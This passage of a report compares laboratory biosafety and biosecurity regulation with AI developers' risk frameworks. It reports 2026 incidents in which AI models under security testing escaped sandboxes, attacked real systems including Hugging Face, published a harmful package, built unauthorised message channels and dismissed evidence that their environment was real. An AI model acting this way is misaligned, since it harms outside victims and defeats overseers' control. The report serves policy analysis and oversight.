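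Canada's equivalent rule applies regardless of who funds the work. Anyone working under a licence must give written notice if they intend to make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. The notice goes to the licence holder and the biological safety officer, not to the government, so the rule's value depends on whether the hospital's officer recognises a dangerous experiment and is willing to challenge a colleague.

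### Dedicated biosecurity offices in Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark passed a separate biosecurity law in 2008. Its Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness licenses organisations that hold listed agents or related materials with potential use in weapons, and inspects their security. Each licence holder must appoint someone responsible for biosecurity. The Danish Working Environment Authority is responsible for protecting laboratory workers from infection. A hospital that holds a listed agent would therefore deal with the centre about the lock on its freezer and with the workplace authority about infection risks from its centrifuge.

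This gives Denmark a body whose staff work full-time on biosecurity, which Canada's evaluators found missing in Canada. Safety work cannot crowd out security at that body, because another authority handles safety. The drawback is that neither authority is responsible for both safety and security in a laboratory. If their demands conflict, the hospital has to reconcile them or persuade the authorities to talk to each other. Someone also has to decide whether an incident is a security matter before choosing whom to call, although for a missing tube of a listed agent the safe choice is the centre.

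The Netherlands also has a specialist office, the Biosecurity Office, but it mainly gives advice. The government founded it in 2012 within the public health institute as a national centre for biosecurity information. Dutch policy was to combine biosafety and biosecurity within organisations, so the office developed its online self-assessment toolkit with the country's biosafety professionals.

The toolkit has up to ten yes-or-no questions in each of eight areas: awareness, personnel reliability, transport, information, accountability for materials, response, management and physical security. Users who are unsure should answer "no" so that they receive the advice for that question. The toolkit lists CWA 15793 as background for the questions, along with national laws and the Dutch code of conduct. It does not test whether a laboratory meets each clause of CWA 15793.

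The toolkit's scoring is stricter than that of most compliance surveys. A laboratory's overall score is its lowest score in any area, not its average, which suits security because a thief needs only one weak point. For example, a laboratory with 90% in seven areas and 30% in awareness would score 30% overall, although its average would be 82.5%.

The toolkit's developers illustrated it with two invented organisations, the university hospital and a pharmaceutical company that makes influenza vaccines, and did not publish results from real laboratories. The company has strict entry controls, background checks and good records, but it loses points on management because it has not integrated biosafety and biosecurity. The developers therefore considered integration good practice, but the example is not evidence that it improved anything. Answers are anonymous and the website doesn't store them,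 so laboratories can be honest about their weaknesses. However, the office cannot learn from the website whether laboratories that used the toolkit became more secure.

### What country scores measure

In its 2023 report, as Garbuglia and colleagues summarise it, the Global BioLabs project at King's College London scored countries on how they govern biosafety and biosecurity, using criteria such as legislation, risk assessment, incident planning and training. On biosafety, Australia and Canada scored 18 out of 20, while Saudi Arabia scored 1 out of 18. On biosecurity, the United States and France scored the full 18 points and Gabon scored 1. The different maximums for biosafety suggest an error in at least one of the figures.

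These scores vary enormously between countries. Garbuglia and colleagues do not give both scores for any one country, so their data cannot show whether safety and security diverge within countries. Canada is better evidence of such a divergence. It came close to full marks on biosafety, and its own evaluators say it consistently does well in international comparisons, but they also found its biosecurity requirements limited.

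Scores like these mostly reflect the rules a country has written. They don't measure how often inspectors open freezers or whether laboratories count their tubes. They also give no reason to prefer a merged law, since Canada and the United States both scored well, though on different subjects.

### Why the countries are hard to compare

A merged law makes it easier to deal with unexplained events, such as a missing tube, and to cover ordinary microbes that could be involved in either accidents or attacks. A law devoted to security makes it easier to employ specialists and to notice government neglect, because outsiders can look at a separate body and its staff. These advantages follow from the design of the laws, but it is much harder to establish whether either design leads to fewer infections or thefts.

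Canada has far fewer high-risk laboratories than the United States. It had 65 licences for risk group 3 in 2019, against about 1,650 level 3 laboratories in the American count. One licence can cover several laboratories, so the true ratio is smaller, but Canadian inspectors could still plausibly know all their high-risk sites in a way that American inspectors could not. Laboratory counts are also unreliable. Garbuglia and colleagues found totals of 43, 69 and 110 for the world's level 4 laboratories, depending on the source.

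A country's wealth matters at least as much. Of 34 African countries with a level 3 laboratory, 32 lack regulations, legislation or mandatory training on biosafety. For them, having an enforced law is probably more important than whether it merges biosafety and biosecurity. Zhang recommends that a country spend the first year on legal authority, oversight of institutions and disease surveillance, and introduce ISO 35001 over the next two years, because someone must first have the power to assign responsibility. This order is sensible, although it is based on Zhang's synthesis of 37 sources and not on a trial.

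Differences in enforcement also distort the results. Canada requires its licensed laboratories to report every suspected infection, while the United States has no equivalent rule for unlisted microbes, so their accident counts are not comparable. Comparing one country before and after a change in its law would avoid some of these problems. This can't be done for Canada, which might have been the ideal case, because its licensing and compulsory incident reporting began together at the end of 2015, so there is no earlier count.

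## How AI risk frameworks combine or separate accidents, misuse and security

Companies that develop AI also have to decide whether to manage accidents and deliberate harm together, and most have less law to guide them than a laboratory in Canada or Denmark. Unlike laboratories, they also have to manage the risk that an AI system will itself get around the controls on it.

### Malfunction, misuse, theft and misalignment

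Suppose a company has trained an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software, and customers use it online to repair their own programs.

If the model suggests a repair that crashes a hospital's booking system, that is a malfunction, an error that nobody wanted. If a customer asks the model for flaws in someone else's software in order to break in, that is misuse. Someone could also steal the model by copying its weights and run it without the company's safeguards. The model could also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Unlike most malfunctions, misaligned actions can be very competent. For example, a model told to find a flaw might break into the computer that holds the answers.

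| AI event | Closest laboratory event | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A tube leaks in the centrifuge | The same fault appears in every copy of the model |
| Misuse by a user | Someone steals bacteria for an attack | The user already has access and takes nothing |
| Theft of weights | Someone steals a tube | The original stays where it was |
| Misalignment | None | The source of the harm can work against the controls |

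Malfunctions fit the laboratory categories best, since a company can count them and learn from them much as a laboratory learns from broken tubes.

Misuse of AI fits the biorisk standards badly. Anyone who wants to attack people with the hospital's tularaemia bacteria must first get them out of the building, whereas an AI company gives its customers access on purpose. A closer comparison would be a laboratory that ran experiments for any paying customer. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its Threat Intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. The people behind them tried to use Anthropic's own Claude models, so locks and staff background checks would not have stopped them. A company has to guard against such users by training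 the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and out, and watching for suspicious accounts.

Theft of model weights looks more like theft from a laboratory, but an inventory would not reveal it because the thief makes a copy. The closest laboratory case is an insider who takes a sample too small to be missed and grows more from it. Theft also undermines the controls on misuse, since a thief can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

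Misalignment is the hardest risk to place among accidents, misuse and security. A misaligned model is not a threat in ISO 35001's sense, because it is not a person and nobody has to intend the harm it does. But it can look for a way around a safeguard, as a thief who finds the freezer locked might try the incubator. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes threat modelling as risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm, such as a cyber criminal or terrorist. A company that used threat modelling only for people would treat misalignment as an ordinary accident. It might then assume that a barrier that had held for a year would keep holding, although the next model could be better at getting past it.

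### What the main frameworks merge

The general frameworks come from standards bodies and governments. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The EU has a Code of Practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and European standards bodies are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own frameworks.

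The table compares them on the three things that the laboratory standards try to share.

| Framework | One risk assessment? | One set of controls? | One responsible person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, but companies can assess information security under another standard | Partly | No, management assigns the roles |
| NIST framework | Yes, with safety and security measured separately | It prescribes no fixed set | No, each organisation decides |
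| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for large-scale risks | No, safety and security have separate commitments | No, it divides the work among four functions |
| European standards for the AI Act | No, risk management and cybersecurity are separate documents | No | No, each provider decides |
| Anthropic | Largely, in a shared Risk Report | No, deployment and security are separate | The 2024 version named one officer for the policy |
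| OpenAI | Partly, one group reviews assessments by type of capability | No, safeguards against users, models and thieves are separate | No, leadership decides on the group's advice |
| Google DeepMind | Partly, with different thresholds for misuse and misalignment | No, deployment and security are separate | No, internal councils review the response |

Most of these frameworks assess accidents, misuse and security in one process but control them separately, much as laboratories end up with separate biosafety and biosecurity assessments in one file. None has an equivalent of CEN's biorisk management advisor, who covers both subjects and can stop the work.

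### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same template as ISO 35001, with clauses on leadership, planning, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An organisation must assess and treat its AI risks, audit itself and hold management reviews. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. This is a useful addition because a standard ISO risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives.

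ISO/IEC 42001 is less specific than ISO 35001 about who does the work. ISO 35001 specifies a committee and an advisor, while ISO/IEC 42001 only requires top management to assign the relevant responsibilities. ISO/IEC 42001 also does not divide its risk assessment into hazards and threats. It includes security among the objectives that an organisation may want to consider, but ISO already has a much better-known standard for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, which follows the same template. A company can be certified to both standards and run them as one management system. It can also hold only the AI certificate, so a customer who sees that certificate should not assume that an auditor has closely examined how the company protects its model weights.

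NIST's AI risk management framework applies the same four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) to every kind of risk. However, NIST lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate qualities of a trustworthy system, and refers readers to its existing cybersecurity guidance for much of the material on security and resilience. It asks executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk but does not say whether one person should oversee both safety and security. NIST does not certify organisations against the framework, so their decisions may not receive any outside review.

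### One assessment and two sets of controls in the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the laboratory standards. Independent experts wrote the Code to help developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

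Signatories carry out one assessment of "systemic risks", which are risks specific to the most capable models that could have a significant effect on the EU market or on society. They identify the risks, write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the result is acceptable. Four risks are always on the list:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
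- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Misuse and misalignment therefore go through the same steps, and accidents appear beside attacks in the first item.

The Code counts a model's vulnerability to theft or leakage as a source of risk, not as a fifth risk. This makes sense, because a stolen model does no harm until someone runs it, and that harm then falls under one of the four risks. A laboratory could usefully think about theft of its pathogen samples in the same way.

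The Code permits a risk matrix, so a developer could repeat the hospital's mistake of scoring a well-recorded accident and a guess about an adversary on one grid. But for the four listed risks, it also requires tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities. A developer might, for example, set a tier at the point where a model can find and exploit serious software flaws without expert help. Testers can measure this without guessing how many criminals will try. WHO's rating of laboratory material by its consequences is similar and has the same kind of weakness. A capability indicates how bad an attack could be, but a lock or a filter does not change it, so developers still have to judge separately how well their controls work.

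The controls come under two separate commitments. Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving access in stages. Security mitigations protect the model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Signatories must name the adversaries their security mitigations are meant to stop. At a minimum, these must include an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The laboratory standards are far less specific and leave each organisation to decide which thieves to defend against.

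Developers need not meet the security commitment for a model less capable than one anyone can already download, and the commitment ends once they publish the weights. Safety duties have no such exemption. Sandia National Laboratories lets laboratories leave out microbes that are common in nature for much the same reason, since there is little point in guarding what a thief can easily get elsewhere.

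The two sets of controls overlap in the definition of an insider threat, which covers hostile acts by people with inside access, hostile acts by AI models (including a model that copies its own weights out of storage), and accidental leaks. This is broader than ISO's 2026 guide, which counts unwitting insiders but only human ones. The definition means that a developer's security staff have to deal with misalignment. The safety staff do too, because the Code puts techniques against a model that undermines its other safeguards under safety.

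The Code divides responsibility into four functions: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer can meet the requirement by giving ownership to the executives who run research or products, and monitoring to an executive who runs neither. The monitoring executive's independence is similar to that of CEN's advisor, but the executive has a stronger position as a member of top management. However, the Code does not give this executive authority to halt an experiment. It requires the company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and lets the company decide who can refuse permission.

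### Separate European standards for risk and cybersecurity

The AI Act has another set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC are writing the standards for these. Unlike CWA 15793, they cover risk management (prEN 18228) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) in separate drafts. A third draft, on quality management (prEN 18286), covers the organisation as a whole.

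This division follows the Act, which covers risk management and cybersecurity in separate articles. The division lets cybersecurity specialists write their own document, but a small company will have to read several standards and find for itself where they conflict.

"Misuse" also has a wider meaning in this part of the Act. Providers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes any predictable use outside the system's intended purpose. A manager who used a hiring tool to decide on promotions would be misusing it in this sense, even with good intentions. A company that worked from both the high-risk rules and the Code could easily have two teams using the word differently.

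### Anthropic's safety levels and their origin in biosafety

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. More capable models would need a higher level, as more dangerous microbes do.

Biosafety levels deal mainly with escape. Anthropic had to cover more, so it divided the measures at each level into containment and deployment. Deployment measures dealt with the harm a model could do in use, and containment measures with the risks of merely having it. Anthropic's two examples of containment risks were the theft of a model that could help make weapons and a model escaping by itself during internal use. In a laboratory, the theft would be a biosecurity event and the escape something like a biosafety event. Anthropic put them together because strong barriers around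 the model's weights help against both.

In the 2024 version, Anthropic turned containment into a security standard. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, that version's levels covered testing, deployment and security, with capability thresholds that triggered stronger safeguards. Deployment and security each had their own standard, so a model could need level 3 for one and level 2 for the other. A laboratory's single containment level doesn't separate safety from security in this way, although a sample may be safe to handle in an ordinary room and still need strong protection against theft.

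Security requirements have since become more demanding. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, under version 3 of the policy, the level 3 safeguards still apply and Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. CEN's agreement does not go that far. It has the laboratory director sign the biorisk policy and nowhere describes the director as a possible thief.

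The levels now matter less to the policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has main sections on industry recommendations, a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, and moves its notes on the levels to an appendix. The Risk Reports bring the risks together in one document for outside reviewers. According to Anthropic's change log, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of the board, has been able to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers since April.

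### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts risks by what a model can do, tracking biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It then lists separate safeguards against malicious users, a misaligned model and theft of the model. One capability can call for all three. For example, a model that is good at hacking could help a criminal, hack on its own initiative and be worth stealing.

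According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company assesses capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership, while a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation oversees both safety and security. Oversight is thus combined at the top, similar to a laboratory's biorisk management committee, while the teams below remain specialised.

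The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" beyond which a model could do severe harm. It has levels for misuse, for the automation of AI research and, more tentatively, for misalignment. For each dangerous capability, the company considers security against theft separately from safeguards on use. Internal councils review the plan when a model approaches one of these levels, and no single officer has to approve both the security and the safeguards.

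### When AI models broke into real systems

These frameworks met a practical test in 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests.

The tests were part of the companies' risk assessment. To learn how much a model could help a criminal hacker, testers give it hacking exercises in an isolated environment and turn off the safeguards that would normally block such work. A laboratory has a similar problem when it must grow a microbe to find out how dangerous it is. In this case, a test designed to measure the risk of misuse gave the models an opportunity to cause a different kind of harm.

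OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Many were stuck on test questions that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and were looking for the answers. The models also found ways to message one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

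Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July, after the company reviewed about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. In one case, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar event.

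### Which category the incidents belonged to

No person set out to attack the victims, so the incidents were not misuse, and nobody stole the companies' weights. But "accident" is also an odd word for an attack that a model planned and carried out over many hours. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew the source, and reasonably treated it as an intrusion by an attacker. The event was a security breach for Hugging Face and a failed test for the company that caused it.

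In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they could reach was part of the simulation. But *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, called the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

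The change came from better evidence. The July account had relied heavily on the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. For the September account, researchers restarted the model that had published the harmful package from various points in its run and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but still went ahead until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, which looked reassuring in July. It usually carried on when researchers reran it, so the original stop may have been luck.

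A separate event also weakens the explanation that a faulty connection was to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

A laboratory with a missing tube can usually tell whether the cause was a mistake or a theft by finding the tube or the thief. But Anthropic revised its judgment even though it had complete records of what its models did and wrote. It has since agreed to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate all four incidents, so the classification could change again.

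The classification affects the remedy. If the cause is a faulty test environment, the company should repair it, but if the cause is misalignment, the company also has to change how it trains its models, because the next environment will have some other fault. Anthropic is doing both. It believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but also wants its models to behave well when isolation fails.

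### Which team had the information

OpenAI's account shows what can happen when no single team is responsible for an event of this kind. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a model working through a task by itself) using the improvised message channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the models had overloaded an internal service, security staff opened an incident, closed the weaknesses they found and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message channel or understand what it meant. The models rebuilt the channel within days, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July.

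The security staff found the hole and closed it, as a security department normally would. This was not enough because the models looked for another hole, which someone who had studied the May observations might have expected. A similar problem arises in a laboratory when a report of a missing tube never reaches the other department. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding to it can require alignment, safety and security specialists as well as those who train the models.

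OpenAI's response partly resembles a merger, because it is adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems or allow them to restart. When an alert calls out safety, security and research staff, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was to let the activity continue. The new arrangement is close to the power to stop work that CEN gives to one independent advisor, except that a group of responders holds it.

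OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, which makes that incident easier to catch. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on its own incidents and found that one type would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's written claim that everything around it was simulated. An auditor who relies on a laboratory's paperwork can accept false claims in the same way.

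Anthropic's problem was partly about how it and its partner shared responsibility. Neither company had checked the connection properly or watched the test records closely enough to notice what was wrong. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which handles misuse by customers, might never have seen these cases, because no customer was involved.

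### Which reporting duty applied

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has one reporting route for accidents, theft and misalignment involving the most capable AI models. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to METR's summary of the law, these incidents include death or injury from loss of control over a model, unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls.

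Even so, the summer's incidents did not trigger the reporting duty, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody had died or been injured. For deception, the law also requires the model's behaviour to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. The companies chose to tell the public, and a company that had kept quiet would probably have broken no reporting rule in California.

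In Canada, a hospital must report a missing tube even if nobody has fallen ill. California combined accidents, misuse and security but set the reporting threshold at severe harm, so it missed an event that an ordinary laboratory regulator would have wanted reported. However, the reports must state whether an incident involved a company's internal use of its model, so lawmakers had considered problems that arise before release.

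OpenAI has since asked for stricter laws that would require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Fortune, 2026). The proposal would close the gap, although OpenAI has just suffered such an incident and has already started paying for these measures, so it has an interest in seeing its competitors pay for them too.

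Signatories of the EU Code have a wider duty. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role, even if nobody was hurt. The Code's examples include cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of weights. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for deaths, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Because the deadline depends on the type of harm, a developer does not need to decide whether the cause was misuse or misalignment before it reports. This suits cases like these, in which the cause took months to establish.

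It is less clear whether the AI Act behind the Code covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites Barry Scannell, a partner at an Irish law firm, who told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. It also cites an unnamed European Commission official, who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the rules during a test but argued that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers.

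The Commission has sent both companies two rounds of questions. The second asked how many incidents had happened, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission gained the power to impose them on 2 August, after the July break-ins, which gives the companies another possible objection.

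## The case for and against one combined system for AI risk

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its procedures so that safety, security and research staff respond to the same alerts. Some writers on AI risk want developers to go further and manage safety and security together, much as laboratories do under ISO 35001. Others want each field to keep its own methods and specialists. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because "one system" can mean several things.

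### Three designs

In a full merger, a developer analyses accidents, misuse, theft and misalignment with one method and ranks them by one score. In a shared system, the developer has one policy, one committee and one set of audits, but analyses unintended failures and adversaries separately. In coordinated systems, safety and security each have their own policy, staff and audits, but must exchange information and settle conflicts.

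| Design | What safety and security share | What stays separate | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Everything, including the risk score | Nothing | Leaks and thefts scored on one matrix |
| Shared system | Policy, committee, incident reports, audits | Risk analysis and the experts who do it | Sandia's two assessments with jointly managed controls |
| Coordinated systems | Information and a way to settle conflicts | Policy, staff, analysis, audits | The two cooperating committees that WHO accepts |

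The laboratory standards would allow a full merger of biosafety and biosecurity analysis. CEN defines biorisk as a single quantity and suggests a matrix with high, moderate and low zones. But it lets each laboratory choose its own method, and specialists have mostly written separate methods for the two, so in practice the standards are a shared system rather than a full merger. Sandia National Laboratories has one assessment for biosafety and another for biosecurity, Canada requires a separate biosecurity assessment, and WHO rates security risks by their consequences alone.

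### Who supports which design

Nobody appears to have used ISO 35001 or CWA 15793 to argue for or against any of these designs for AI. Writers on AI have taken other lessons from biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions biosafety and nuclear safety as sources of general tools, such as planned audits, standard documentation and several layers of defence. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses nuclear power, aviation and the oversight of life-science research that could be misused as models for reporting AI incidents, because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people in a short time.

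Most recent work supports something like a shared system. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety, which covers unintended harm, from security, which covers deliberate attacks, but want both in one risk management framework. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) take a similar view and add that a framework has to mention both explicitly, or people will forget one. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) also treats them as complementary parts of one framework, although Cisco sells security products and gains if customers want both from one supplier.

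Some writers would rather extend safety to cover security, or the reverse. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, says that a safety assessment can often include threat modelling, because a threat can count as a type of hazard. This comes close to a theoretical basis for full merger, though Khlaaf still treats threat modelling as a distinct technique within the larger safety assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also starts from safety and follows ISO's general standard for risk management. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) instead starts from security and applies three cybersecurity frameworks to the most capable models.

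The best-developed proposal for coordinated systems comes from engineering. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams work fairly independently but exchange the right information at set points. Johnson and Kelly think joint work is hard because the two professions differ in their processes, language and outlook, and a merger would not remove those differences.

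### Overlapping controls

Supporters of merging AI safety and security often start with the controls that both need. Access limits, activity logs, monitoring and an incident plan are useful whether a model malfunctions, a thief breaks in or an AI agent starts acting without permission. Lin and colleagues, for example, want real-time monitoring to cover both dangerous anomalies and signs of a break-in.

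Laboratory practice partly supports this premise. Inventories and restricted access reduce both accidents and theft, while gloves and vaccines have almost no effect on theft. Some AI controls also address only one kind of risk. Encrypting a model's stored weights makes them harder to steal but does not improve the model's medical advice.

The overlap is also uneven. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If noise on the line changes the text, the number no longer matches and Bob knows something went wrong. But if Eve intercepts the message, she can change the text and calculate a new checksum, and Bob won't notice. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob. That code also detects random noise, so it covers both attacks and accidents, whereas the checksum covers only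 accidents.

A developer who wants one control to cover both malfunctions and attacks should design it with the attacker in mind. A log of an agent's actions is enough to investigate most malfunctions, but it is of little use against an agent or intruder that can edit it.

Overlap is a good reason to share controls, and perhaps the staff who run them, but not to share the analysis. Sandia National Laboratories reached the same conclusion for laboratories.

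### Conflicts between safety and security

Safety and security can also conflict. Explaining how a model works helps researchers find faults, but can also help attackers find weaknesses. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users. Lin and colleagues mention both conflicts, and Zhao adds that safety features can let attackers in. For example, attackers could use the remote diagnostic connections and emergency maintenance passwords that exist so engineers can fix a machine quickly.

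Suppose a monitor detects an AI agent using an unapproved channel to send messages. Safety researchers may want to let it run for another hour to learn what it is trying to do, while security staff want to disconnect it immediately. If each team reports to a different executive, the agent may keep running while the two sides argue.

The laboratory evidence is useful but limited. Joint emergency planning makes a hospital decide before a fire how its door locks should work, but CEN does not say whether safety or security should take priority. No study has compared how well merged and separate organisations resolve such conflicts.

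So someone needs authority over both fields and must be available quickly. A shared system provides this through its committee and senior manager. Coordinated systems can too, if the duty to coordinate specifies who decides. Only requiring two departments to consult each other would not have helped with the agent.

### Events with more than one cause

The best argument for joining the fields is that some events belong to both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of what a strict division can miss. It examines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for a company called RobotCorp. The case covered an AI that might scheme against the company and left misuse to a separate safety case.

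The reviewers compared the RobotCorp case with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority and found that it did not consider that the AI might influence employees, help a malicious employee gain new skills, or open the company's systems to an outsider. An insider event can involve people and AI working together, knowingly or not, and an outsider may be manipulating either of them. If one team studied only the AI and another studied only the people, both could overlook this even if they worked carefully.

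Zhao gives a similar example from cars. A manufacturer argues that its self-driving system is safe because it has dealt with every dangerous situation it identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car's sensors interpret the road, so a security failure invalidates the safety argument. Zhao points out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so reviewers who hear of an *anquan* problem may ask for a better analysis of driving hazards and never ask about the update check.

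Laboratories also have events that could be safety or security failures, such as a tube that goes missing for unknown reasons, and Canada's single reporting route handles these well. But laboratory experience is no guide to handling an AI that persuades an employee to help it, because bacteria cannot persuade people.

This argument supports shared reporting and a joint review of where the two analyses meet, but it does not require a single analysis. Zhao draws the opposite lesson, that people have to keep safety and security distinct before they can study how one affects the other. Industry has not finished studying those effects. A recent review cited by Zhao found that most research looks at how security affects safety, and that models of effects in both directions are still lacking.

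### Whether small developers can run two systems

Supporters of a merger can also argue that a small company cannot afford two policies, two committees and two audits. CEN describes small organisations as places where a few people make the decisions and each does a wide variety of tasks. In an AI company with five employees, the same engineer probably handles both faulty outputs and stolen passwords, so safety and security work are already combined in practice.

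There is little evidence from laboratories on whether one combined system takes less work than two separate ones. The Armenian laboratory needed a year and foreign support to build one merged system, and Morris lists the barriers to certification in New Zealand. These cases show that one system is demanding, but nobody has published what two would have required of the same laboratory. CEN expected organisations that already had quality or safety management systems to save effort when adding one for biorisk, because all of them follow a similar pattern. This weakens the argument that combining systems saves work, since a company could use the same meetings, forms and audits for separate safety and security standards.

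The argument also matters less for the companies whose models could do the most damage, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because they can afford specialists in both fields. Small companies more often build products on someone else's model and do not hold its weights, so they have less to protect. Their main job is to work out what could go wrong in their own product. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which would suit them better than a copy of a large developer's system.

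A small company would probably do best with one management routine and two short analyses. It could spend an hour on what might go wrong by accident, then an hour on what someone might do on purpose, preferably with an outside security specialist present for the second.

### Adversaries adapt

People who want to keep the fields apart stress that an adversary responds to defences. Qi and colleagues express the difference as two mathematical problems. For accidents, a developer tries to reduce the average loss over the situations it expects:

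minimise (average loss over expected situations)

For adversaries, it tries to reduce the worst loss that an attacker can bring about:

minimise (largest loss an attacker can cause)

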